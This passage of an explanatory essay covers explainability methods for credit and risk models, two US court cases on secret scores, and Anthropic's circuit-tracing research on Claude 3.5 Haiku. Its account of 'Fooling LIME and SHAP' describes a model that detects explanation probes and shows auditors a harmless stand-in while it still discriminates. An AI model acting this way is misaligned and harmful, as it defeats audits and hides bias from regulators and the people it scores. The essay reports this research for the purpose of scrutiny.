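| v(none) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| v(income) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| v(history) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| v(both) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Share of income | **0.35** | 0.15 |
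| Share of history | 0.25 | **0.35** |

Her income hardly stands out among people who also earn little, but her credit history does. The main reason has therefore changed from income to credit history, although the applicant, the model and her score are the same. Both sets of shares are exact, so a more careful calculation would not settle which set belongs in the letter.

Scorecards have the same ambiguity. When a model adds up points, each input contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which inputs are added, so its Shapley value is the applicant's points for that input minus the reference group's average. The shortfalls in the scorecard table are therefore the applicant's Shapley values in points, with the sign reversed. The bureau's commentary in effect approves Shapley values for scorecards and lets the lender choose between two reference groups.

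Opaque models can be harder to explain than scorecards because their inputs can affect risk in combination. For example, with all applicants as the reference group, an applicant's income alone might raise her estimated risk by 0.2 and her credit history alone by 0.1, while together they raise it by 0.6. Half of that increase comes from the combination, and the Shapley formula splits that half equally between the two inputs. A letter that lists income and history as separate reasons does not show that they acted together. The calculation also grows quickly, because the number of sets of inputs doubles with each added input and passes a million at 20. SHAP therefore often estimates the shares, which can make them less accurate.

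#### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how a change in a person's data would have changed the result, which the Court of Justice thought might be enough for CK. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives a method for finding one. It searches for an altered application x′ that minimises λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term pulls the model's output f(x′) towards the desired result y′, with λ setting the strength of the pull, and the second term, d, keeps x′ close to the real application x.

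A counterfactual is true of the model, however complicated the model is, as long as the model approves the altered application, whereas a LIME formula is only an approximation. The lender does not need a reference group, but it does need to define how "close" an altered application is to the original. Earning $5,000 more and paying off one credit card might both lead to approval, and which is the smaller change depends on how the lender weighs dollars against cards. One refusal may have dozens of true counterfactuals, and a lender, like Dun & Bradstreet, could mention only the one that reflects least badly on it.

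### When the explanations disagree

The invented numbers above could be unusual. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree in practice. They interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as a disagreement and compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four data sets of loan applicants, criminal defendants, news texts and images. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, in what order, and whether an input had pushed the prediction up or down. The disagreement tended to be worse for more complex models.

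They also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked what they would do. In 86% of the answers, the participants used a rule of thumb, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. If a lender has no view on which method to use, the reasons in its letter to an applicant may depend on which one its data scientist prefers.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a lender could also hide discrimination from these methods. Both methods test a model on artificial cases, many of which don't resemble any real person. The researchers trained a detector to tell artificial cases from real ones. Their system then sent real cases to a model that discriminated, and artificial cases to a model that did not discriminate and used unrelated inputs.

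"Fooling LIME and SHAP" tested a way to hide a model's discrimination from both explanation methods, using data on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. On the defendants' data, the discriminating model's predictions depended only on race, and LIME correctly ranked race first. After the model was given a detector for the artificial inputs LIME generates, LIME gave an irrelevant input as the main reason, although every real defendant's prediction still depended only on race. SHAP was harder to fool, partly because its shares have to add up to the prediction, but the attack worked on it too.

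A lender is unlikely to build such a system by accident, but the experiment shows that an examiner who looked only at the explanations would have found nothing wrong. Testing the model's outcomes for different groups of real people would have exposed the bias, much as Amsterdam found bias in Smart Check.

#### What attributions cannot show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of these problems have no technical solution. Their theorems cover methods, including SHAP, that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

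Suppose two lenders' models each predict an applicant's risk from her debts alone, and both put her risk at 0.7 and the average at 0.2. Completeness requires the inputs' shares to add up to the difference, so the share of debts is 0.5 in both models. In the first model, paying off $1,000 would lower her risk to 0.3. In the second, whose predictions rise and fall sharply around her level of debt, the same payment would raise it to 0.75. She therefore cannot tell from the share whether paying off $1,000 would help.

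The theorems extend this to any number of inputs and to any family of models flexible enough to bend in this way, including neural networks. If a test based on the attributions is guaranteed to detect a model's reaction to an input 80% of the time when the reaction exists, it cannot be guaranteed to correctly report no reaction more than 20% of the time when there is none. Tossing a weighted coin would give the same guarantees. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and running the model repeatedly to find out, so a lender that wants to know the effect of paying off $1,000 should change that entry and rerun the model.

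These are worst-case results, and a lender can avoid part of the problem. For example, it can constrain a tree ensemble so that higher debts never lower the predicted risk, which rules out the jagged model. The theorems would then not apply in the same form, but the reference group would still matter.

#### Explanations between opponents

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that these explanations do not serve their legal purpose when the parties have opposed interests. An imperfect explanation can still help an engineer debug her own model, because she wants the truth, but a lender and a refused applicant have opposed interests. The lender chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the reference data, so it can try several combinations and send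 the applicant whichever result it prefers. In the researchers' experiments, which included German credit data, different methods gave similar explanations for simple models but different ones for complex models. They argued that an applicant cannot check the explanation she receives because there is no true explanation to compare it with.

A regulator could check more, since it can demand access to the model. But Bordt and colleagues pointed out that someone with that access can test the model directly and hardly needs the lender's explanation. They argued that post-hoc explanations do not achieve the aims of transparency laws, and that legislators should state which aim they are pursuing and look for a better way to reach it.

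A decent reply is that lenders and applicants have opposed interests whenever a lender gives reasons, even if a loan officer writes them by hand. Loan officers can be selective, but lawmakers still require reasons, and they also require records and punish false statements. Regulators could also remove most of the lender's freedom by prescribing a method and a reference group, as the bureau has partly done for scorecards. Shapley values would still not be a guide to what an applicant should do, but lenders could no longer choose a method or reference group to get the reasons they prefer, and an examiner could recompute the reasons in a thousand letters and look for mismatches.

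### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders and courts should use models that people can understand directly, so that they don't have to rely on explanations produced afterward. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and neither the lender nor the applicants know which ones those are.

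Rudin's other main argument is that opaque models often bring no benefit. For structured data with meaningful inputs, such as the entries on a loan form, she rejected the common assumption that a model has to become harder to understand as it becomes more accurate. Many models usually predict about equally well on such data, and she reasoned that a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, using only age, sex and previous offences, that predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts.

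In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants were asked to train an opaque model on home-equity credit data and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a model that people could read directly, and reported that it was about as accurate as the best opaque models they could build.

A readable model also makes errors easier to find. An applicant who has the scorecard can notice that the lender counted a late payment twice. Rudin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder alternative would require developers of opaque models to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task.

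Some replies concern the size of the accuracy gap. Rudin's claim is about structured data, but some lenders now want to use long records of bank transactions, where a complex model may find patterns that a scorecard misses. Even a small gain in accuracy is worth a lot of money across millions of loans, and it could also benefit some people whom a cruder model would wrongly refuse. The milder proposal suits this objection because it would force lenders to show how big the gain is.

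Others doubt that readability achieves as much as she hopes. Smart Check's readable curves did not reveal its bias, and the Dutch State kept SyRI's simple model secret. The scorecard above also shows that even a perfectly readable model can leave open which reasons are the principal ones. But the scorecard's ambiguity is easy to see and comes from one choice, the comparison group. With a tree ensemble, the reasons also depend on the method used to compute them, the settings and the interactions.

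Rudin's argument about faithfulness is the easiest to dispute. It applies to LIME, which imitates a model, but an explanation of one decision can be true without imitating the whole model. A counterfactual states exactly how the model would answer one altered application, though the applicant may read more into it than that.

### Scoring the methods and labelling their limits

Two papers from 2026 accept that lenders will keep using post-hoc explanations, and they try to make those explanations fit for legal use. Both address Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act, among other provisions, but they are equally relevant to American notices.

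Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten widely cited explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. These include whether an explanation names only inputs that influenced the output, whether similar cases get similar explanations, and how easily someone could manipulate an explanation. They asked ChatGPT for first estimates and then changed every one after reviewing the literature. A formula combines the scores into a compliance score between 0 and 1, with weights that depend on which properties an article of the EU AI Act requires.

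SHAP scored 5 for naming only relevant inputs, 5 for naming all of them, and 4 each for stability and resistance to manipulation. LIME scored 2, 2, 1 and 1 on the same four criteria. DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, scored 5 for naming only relevant inputs but 1 for stability, because its random starting points can lead to different answers.

A table like this would stop a company from choosing a method merely because it is popular, and would give its lawyers and engineers a shared list of properties to discuss. But it would not show whether any explanation is good enough. Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores only compare the methods with one another and do not prove compliance. SHAP's score of 4 for resistance to manipulation is also hard to reconcile with the experiments by Slack and colleagues, except as a comparison with LIME. A method's score also cannot help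 with the two-input example above, where SHAP's calculations were exact but still gave two different main reasons.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) starts from the individual explanation instead. Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg worked on both this paper and the one about opposed parties. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

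Her plan relies on a balance above $14,000 also being enough, and on the advice still holding when she is two years older and earns more. She may also assume that the advice holds for people like her. These assumptions can all be false for a complex model. Günther and colleagues give an example of a random forest, a kind of tree ensemble, in which going further in the recommended direction turns an approval back into a refusal. The applicant cannot tell from the bank's letter which kind of model the bank uses.

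An explanation card would state the limits within which the advice from a counterfactual holds. The bank has to calculate a region around the counterfactual in which the model's answer stays the same, and then describe it in plain language. In one example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card's advice to an applicant without savings is to open a savings account and put in at least 100 marks. Her housing and other loans make no difference. But the advice fails if she opens a current account, and it may fail if she changes her job or has more dependants.

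That would fix a defect of counterfactuals, because the lender can find out where the advice stops working and would have to disclose it. The card can also reveal things the lender might prefer to leave out. In the German example, it shows that similar applicants younger than 26.5 are refused for the same reason, which suggests that the tree uses age. ECOA restricts how lenders may use age, and an applicant whose letter mentioned only savings would have had no reason to ask about it.

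An examiner could test the cards' claims by running the model on many applications inside the stated region and looking for one that gets a different answer. The applicant cannot do this, so she could not tell a false card from a true one. A card also does not stop a lender from choosing among several true counterfactuals, or require it to keep the same model until she has saved the money.

The German example is also easy because people can read a small decision tree without a card. For a large ensemble, the region in which an explanation holds may be tiny, and an accurate card would have to include a warning that the advice applies to almost nobody except the person who received it, at the time she received it. For SHAP, Günther and colleagues propose a card that presents several explanations and shows how stable they are. They accept that the shares are informative about the prediction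 only if the inputs do not interact strongly. In the two-input example, half of the increase in risk came from an interaction, so an accurate SHAP card would have to include a warning not to rely on the shares. An American lender that had to print such a warning would struggle to argue that its notice accurately gave the applicant the principal reasons, and Regulation B has no exception for lenders whose models are too complicated to explain accurately.

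## Legal reasons and causal accounts in two American court cases

A statute requires American lenders to give reasons. When a public body relies on a secret score, the person scored can also appeal to the Constitution, which forbids states to take away anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Two courts applied that rule to private companies' secret programs, ten months apart. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider such a score in sentencing a man to prison, and a federal court in Texas let teachers continue their lawsuit against scores that could lead to their dismissal.

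### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ordered a background report, which included scores from COMPAS, the commercial program whose accuracy Rudin later matched with three simple rules. COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending on three scales from one to ten, and Loomis scored high on all of them. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

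Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treats the program as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs different factors. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check the information behind his sentence. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, rejected this argument. She accepted that a defendant must be able to review and verify what a judge relies on. But Loomis had the same report as the judge, which contained the scores and 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts showed the scores to be mistaken.

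This part of the ruling is weak, because correct answers can still produce a wrong score. COMPAS might give too much weight to an early arrest, or compare Loomis with people unlike him. His expert testified that the judge did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis thought COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the State thought it only compared men with men and women with women. The court concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate, without knowing how COMPAS used it.

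The court did restrict what judges may do with the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision. A judge who considers it must also give other factors that "independently support the sentence imposed". Any report containing a COMPAS score must warn the judge in writing that:

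- the company keeps the weights secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised questions about whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
- its developers did not intend it for sentencing

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge had cited the crime and Loomis's record as well as his COMPAS risk score. At a later hearing, the judge said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight.

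Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, a distinction that is hard to enforce when only the judge can tell how much the score influenced him. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the program's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She said the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered a brief on the subject, and she objected to the court's refusal to accept it, writing that "the court needed all the help it could get."

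### Scores that teachers could not check

In 2011 Houston's school district began rating teachers with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. Broadly, the program compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the statewide average, then divided the score by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five groups. The district added low scores to its grounds for not renewing a contract and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Daniel Santos was one teacher rated ineffective. He had won awards for his work with sixth-graders, according to the American Federation of Teachers, a national union.

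In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), nine teachers and their local union sued the district, and Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas had to decide whether the case should go to trial. A teacher facing dismissal is entitled to learn the cause in enough detail to show any error in it. SAS kept the program that produced the scores secret from both the teachers and the district, which did not check the scores it received. The district admitted that a teacher could not recalculate her own score, and the teachers' expert could not do it either, although he had seen far more of the code than any teacher could.

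Even a teacher who found a mistake could not expect a prompt correction. The district had told teachers that it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other scores. Smith described this as a "house-of-cards fragility", because a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's. A small error could also put a teacher in the wrong group, since scores of −1.99 and −2.01 fell into different groups.

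Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples were later destroyed, so the controllers could not have them tested again. They knew the laboratory's general methods and could cross-examine its director, but the appeals court still found the procedure unfair. Smith held that teachers likewise needed a way to check their scores. But SAS did not have to reveal anything. If a public agency bases employment decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

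Smith let only the teachers' claim about procedure go forward. He counted a score as accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method, so this claim could protect teachers only from mistakes such as typing errors. They lost on the separate question of whether the method measured good teaching, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools".

The two sides settled, so there was no trial. Education Week (2017) noted that the district, like the teachers, could not see how SAS calculated the scores. The American Federation of Teachers claimed that the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

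The two rulings are easier to reconcile than their outcomes suggest. Smith cited Loomis's case in a footnote and described the score there as a "non-determinative factor". The Houston school district made a similar claim about its own scores, but Smith did not find it credible that a hearing officer could freely disregard the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers. Without the scores, the judge sentencing Loomis would still have had the crime and the criminal record to consider, but the district would have had no reason for the dismissals that most troubled Smith.

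That distinction is sensible, but it oddly gives a teacher a stronger claim to check a score that threatens her job than it gives a defendant to check one used in sending him to prison. It also depends on knowing what actually influenced the decision. In Wisconsin, the main evidence of that was the judge's own account, given after Loomis had challenged the sentence.

### A reason without a cause, and a cause without a reason

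The trial judge gave legal reasons for Loomis's sentence. A legal reason consists of a rule and the facts that matter under it. The person affected can contest it by disputing the facts or the reading of the rule, and giving it commits the decision-maker to treating the next person with the same facts the same way. A causal account describes what actually produced a result, whether or not those facts justify it.

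Suppose a city may refuse a market-stall licence to anyone who has had a hygiene warning in the past three years, and for no other reason. Ana Ortega has had one. A clerk refuses every application that a program scores below 50 out of 100, and hers scores 44. The city's letter cites the warning. This is a proper legal reason. She can object that the inspector meant the stall next to hers, or complain if the city licenses other traders with the same record. But the program has no information about hygiene warnings and marked her down for her postcode, so the warning played no part in the refusal.

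The city's engineer could instead rerun the program with a different postcode, find that her score rises to 71, and tell her. She would then know exactly what caused the decision about her licence, but she would not have a legal reason for it, because no rule makes a postcode relevant. The second letter would still be far more useful to her in court.

In Houston, the district's rule made low scores a ground for dismissal, and the teacher had a low score, which on paper was a legal reason. But a program had produced the score, and nobody could contest it without knowing how. A legal reason based on a computed score therefore needs a causal account of the score, unlike one based on a hygiene warning.

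Ordinary explanations tend to mix the legal reasons for a decision with its causes. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of research in philosophy and psychology, found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that they accept one or two selected causes instead of a complete list. Ortega, for example, will want to know why the city refused her a license but gave one to the fishmonger. Miller also pointed out that a justification shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how anyone reached it.

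His findings are useful for writing a letter that people will understand, but less useful for judging whether it is true, because whoever selects the one or two causes can leave out the embarrassing one. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) propose a form of explanation closer to legal reasoning, in which software builds arguments for and against an outcome from rules and precedents. Someone could challenge such an explanation step by step, but Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that researchers still have to test the approach in real courts.

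### When a causal account is enough

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, doubted that AI systems are as inexplicable as people say. They looked at what American law demands when it asks people to explain themselves, and found that it mostly wants to know whether and how certain inputs affected the outcome. An explanation should answer at least one of these questions:

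- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed it?
- Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases the same?

They concluded that engineers can usually build systems that answer such questions, though sometimes at considerable expense.

All three questions are about causes. The answers are useful to a court because the law often specifies in advance what must or must not count, such as a child's interests in a custody case or race in a criminal prosecution. Once the engineer has shown that Ortega has no licence because of the postcode, the city's own rule determines whether that was permissible.

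Often no rule settles the matter. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas (2018) argued that people confuse inscrutable models with nonintuitive ones. A model is inscrutable if nobody can understand its rules even with full access to them, and nonintuitive if people can understand the rules but cannot see why they should hold. Suppose the city dropped its hygiene rule and let the program decide, and the program marked down traders who applied late at night. Anyone could understand that rule, but it would be hard to say whether it was fair.

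Selbst and Barocas observed that people fall back on intuition when judging a model's rules. Intuition works for obviously good or bad rules, but machine learning is most valuable when it finds true patterns that nobody would have guessed, and these look strange. Describing the rules is therefore necessary but not sufficient for judging them. Selbst and Barocas recommended also examining how developers built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under, and requiring developers to document the process.

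Such a file would be useful. It might show that the developers included postcodes because these improved the predictions, and that nobody asked whether postcodes stood in for ethnic background. But a record of careful work would not by itself justify refusing a particular trader. Because the developers write the file themselves, an inspector would also have to compare it with the model.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, called explanations of opaque models "fool's gold" for policymakers and preferred models that people can read, even when they are less accurate. Using such models would narrow the gap between reasons and causes. If the city adopted a published scorecard that deducted 20 points for each hygiene warning, explaining how Ortega got her score would also show how the city had applied its rule to her, though the city would still have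 to justify deducting 20 points.

### The case for "justifiable" AI

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the law should ask for justifications. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the grounds offered for it. He points out that nobody expects a judge to describe which neurons fired while she considered a case, but technical methods such as feature attribution often offer something comparable. A bank that sends a refused customer a list of weights formally complies with a duty to explain but leaves her no better off. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction".

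He wants the bank to state the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and to connect them in an argument that the customer and a supervisor can follow. He compares the bank to a judge who consults an expert. Even if judges seldom depart from expert opinions, they cannot justify a judgment by saying only that the expert decided. Likewise, a bank should not be able to explain its decision to a customer only by citing a credit agency's score.

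This is good advice for the letter, and the Court of Justice also thought that a formula alone would have told CK too little. The comparison with experts is less reassuring than it looks, though, because the air traffic controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director, and this did not make up for a test that nobody could repeat. Górski also writes that source code and weights would not give a consumer anything she could act on. He is probably right if she reads them alone, but the teachers' expert testified that nobody could challenge the scores without the equations, code and decision rules.

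The larger danger is that a justification can hide the real reason for a decision. Suppose 60 traders from Ortega's district and 60 from the rest of the city apply for a stall, each with one hygiene warning. The city refuses 48 of the first group and 9 of the second. All 57 refusal letters cite the warning, and each is accurate about the facts and the rule. Only a comparison of the two groups shows that the warning did not decide most of the refusals in her district, and Ortega has only her own letter. The city can hide discrimination this way because the rule says it *may* refuse. If the rule required refusal, every licence granted to a trader with a warning would be evidence that the city was not following it.

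In American law, according to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a person who alleges discrimination must usually bring some evidence of intentional bias before the other side has to explain itself. In areas such as jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough. But someone has to collect those statistics, which is one reason the judges in the SyRI case wanted a risk model that somebody could verify.

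Górski suggests that large language models might write the justifications, using the case file and the output of technical explanation tools. He is cautious because such models present false information as fact, and he proposes adding a layer of logical rules that express how the scoring system works. Without a strong link between the letter and the scoring system, the proposal would make matters worse, because a program that writes persuasive letters would cite the hygiene warning in Ortega's file whether or not it had affected the score. The safeguard would have to include rerunning the scoring program to check whether the ground cited in the letter made any difference, and withholding the letter if it did not.

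### Whether machines face a double standard

Human officials also give reasons that did not influence their decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked shoppers in the 1970s to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and hardly anyone accepted that its position had mattered. Similarly, a judge may sincerely but wrongly believe that a high score did not affect his decision.

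In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and three co-authors used this kind of evidence to argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. People justify their actions by citing beliefs, aims and reasons, and nobody asks them to describe their brains. Zerilli and his co-authors thought that explanations of algorithms should take a similar form and should not have to expose the program's inner workings. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also recommended holding AI systems to a standard of explanation similar to that for humans, but only for the present.

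Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes justified, and described situations, including automated driving, in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. Driving is a good example. If a driver misses a stop sign, "I was looking at my phone" explains the mistake, and everyone knows how to prevent it. But if a car's software mistakes a stop sign with a few stickers on it for a speed-limit sign, describing its beliefs and aims explains very little. An engineer has to find out what in the design caused the error, which may affect every car that runs the same software.

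The objection is still right that it would be unreasonable to refuse a better program because it fails a test that no clerk has ever taken.

The same standard can apply to a program and a judge even if we ask for more evidence from the program. In both cases, the ground given for a decision should be lawful and should be the actual ground for it. The evidence differs because an engineer can change one entry and rerun a program in a few seconds, but nobody can make a judge sentence the same man again without having seen the score. It is fair to ask for such a test when it is easy to run, and to rely on weaker safeguards for people, such as appeals and written reasons, because nothing better is available.

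Rerunning COMPAS with different answers would have addressed only part of Loomis's complaint. If Northpointe had allowed it, the justices could have learned what made his scores high, but they would still have had to rely on the judge's statement that the scores had not lengthened his sentence.

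## Tracing how a language model reached an answer

Rerunning a program with one entry changed shows whether that entry mattered, but not what the program did with it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that out. In March 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published two papers on a way of doing this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier. The researchers had complete access to the model, so few people were better placed to explain its answers.

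### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each of its layers, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and artificial neurons then process the information at each token. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and produces a number, called its activity.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single concept such as Texas or debt. Researchers think this is partly because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. They call this superposition.

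Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent three concepts. Activity of (1, 0) stands for debt, (0, 1) for dogs and (0.7, 0.7) for rain. The first neuron is active for both debt and rain, so its value alone is ambiguous. If the activity is (0.7, 0.7), the text may be about rain, or partly about debt and partly about dogs. Rain is the better guess if most texts involve only a few of the possible concepts. Researchers rely on the same assumption when they split a real network's activity into features, which are patterns across many neurons that often match something a person can name.

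### From the model to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues begin by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the neurons of the original model. At each layer ℓ it reads the numbers x that reach the neurons and computes the activity a of its own features:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ × x^ℓ)

W_enc is a table of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its value passes a threshold. The features then try to reproduce y, the output of the original neurons. Features from any layer can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

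ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) × a^1 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) × a^ℓ

Training reduces the squared gap between ŷ and y plus a penalty for having many active features. The penalty reflects the assumption that any text involves only a few concepts. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and on average about 235 were active at each token.

Replacing the original neurons with the transcoder produces a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. For Haiku, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. The researchers also built a replacement for a smaller research model with 18 layers. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the test cases, which excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident.

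#### Error terms and fixed attention

The copy is right only half the time, which is not good enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt (the text given to the model). They run the original on the prompt, measure how far the copy's results differ at every layer and token, and add the difference back as an error term. They also give the copy the original's attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one, and hold them fixed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, but the error terms supply whatever the copy was missing, and nobody can interpret them.

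#### Influence between features

Once attention is fixed, one feature affects another directly through multiplication and addition alone. The influence of feature s on feature t is the activity of s times the weight between them:

influence(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

The influences on a feature add up to its total input. A feature for Texas might receive 4 from a feature for Dallas, 1 from a feature for the word "state" and −0.5 from an error term, for a total of 4.5. Unlike Shapley values, these amounts do not depend on a reference group, because the comparison is always with an inactive feature. The researchers draw the result as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs, and its edges are the influences between them.

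#### Pruning, labelling and testing

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, the researchers ignore the signs of the influences and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting table, the total influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If Dallas supplies 0.6 of the input to Texas and Texas supplies 0.5 of the input to "Austin", the path through Texas gives Dallas an influence of 0.3 on "Austin". The researchers keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.

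Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes, so researchers label the features and group those that have the same role. They label a feature by reading the text snippets in which it was most active. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by software but found human ones more reliable, and no automatic way of grouping features met all their needs. Human labels can also be wrong: when the researchers checked addition features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that they had misread many of them from the snippets alone.

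The graph describes the corrected copy, which might reach the right output in a different way from the original. The researchers therefore change features in the original model, for instance by turning down the Texas group, and check whether the effects match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's output, because their method of intervening guarantees some of the internal effects.

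### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that make the name of a capital city more likely. The Texas and capital groups together activate features that favour the word "Austin". The graph also shows a weaker form of shortcut, with direct links from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. Haiku therefore seems to use both routes at once.

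The researchers then changed these groups in the original model:

| Change inside Haiku | Effect on its answer |
|---|---|
| Turn down the Dallas features | It names other state capitals |
| Turn down the features that favour a capital city | It gives a word that is not a capital |
| Turn down Texas and turn on California | It answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers took the California features from a matching sentence about Oakland. This swap is the best evidence for the two steps. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt produces "Sacramento", but a model that had memorised both sentences would do the same. In the swap, the prompt still referred to Dallas and only the intermediate step had changed. Some swaps to places that were not American states needed a much stronger intervention, so the step may be somewhat specific to states.

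### Sums, rhymes and a hidden goal

Haiku adds 36 and 59 correctly, but by a different method from the one taught in schools. One set of features estimates the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. Another set handles only the last digits and works like a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. Haiku then answered 98, which keeps the original tens digit but takes its last digit from 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92, but Haiku gave 91, so the account is broadly right but incomplete.

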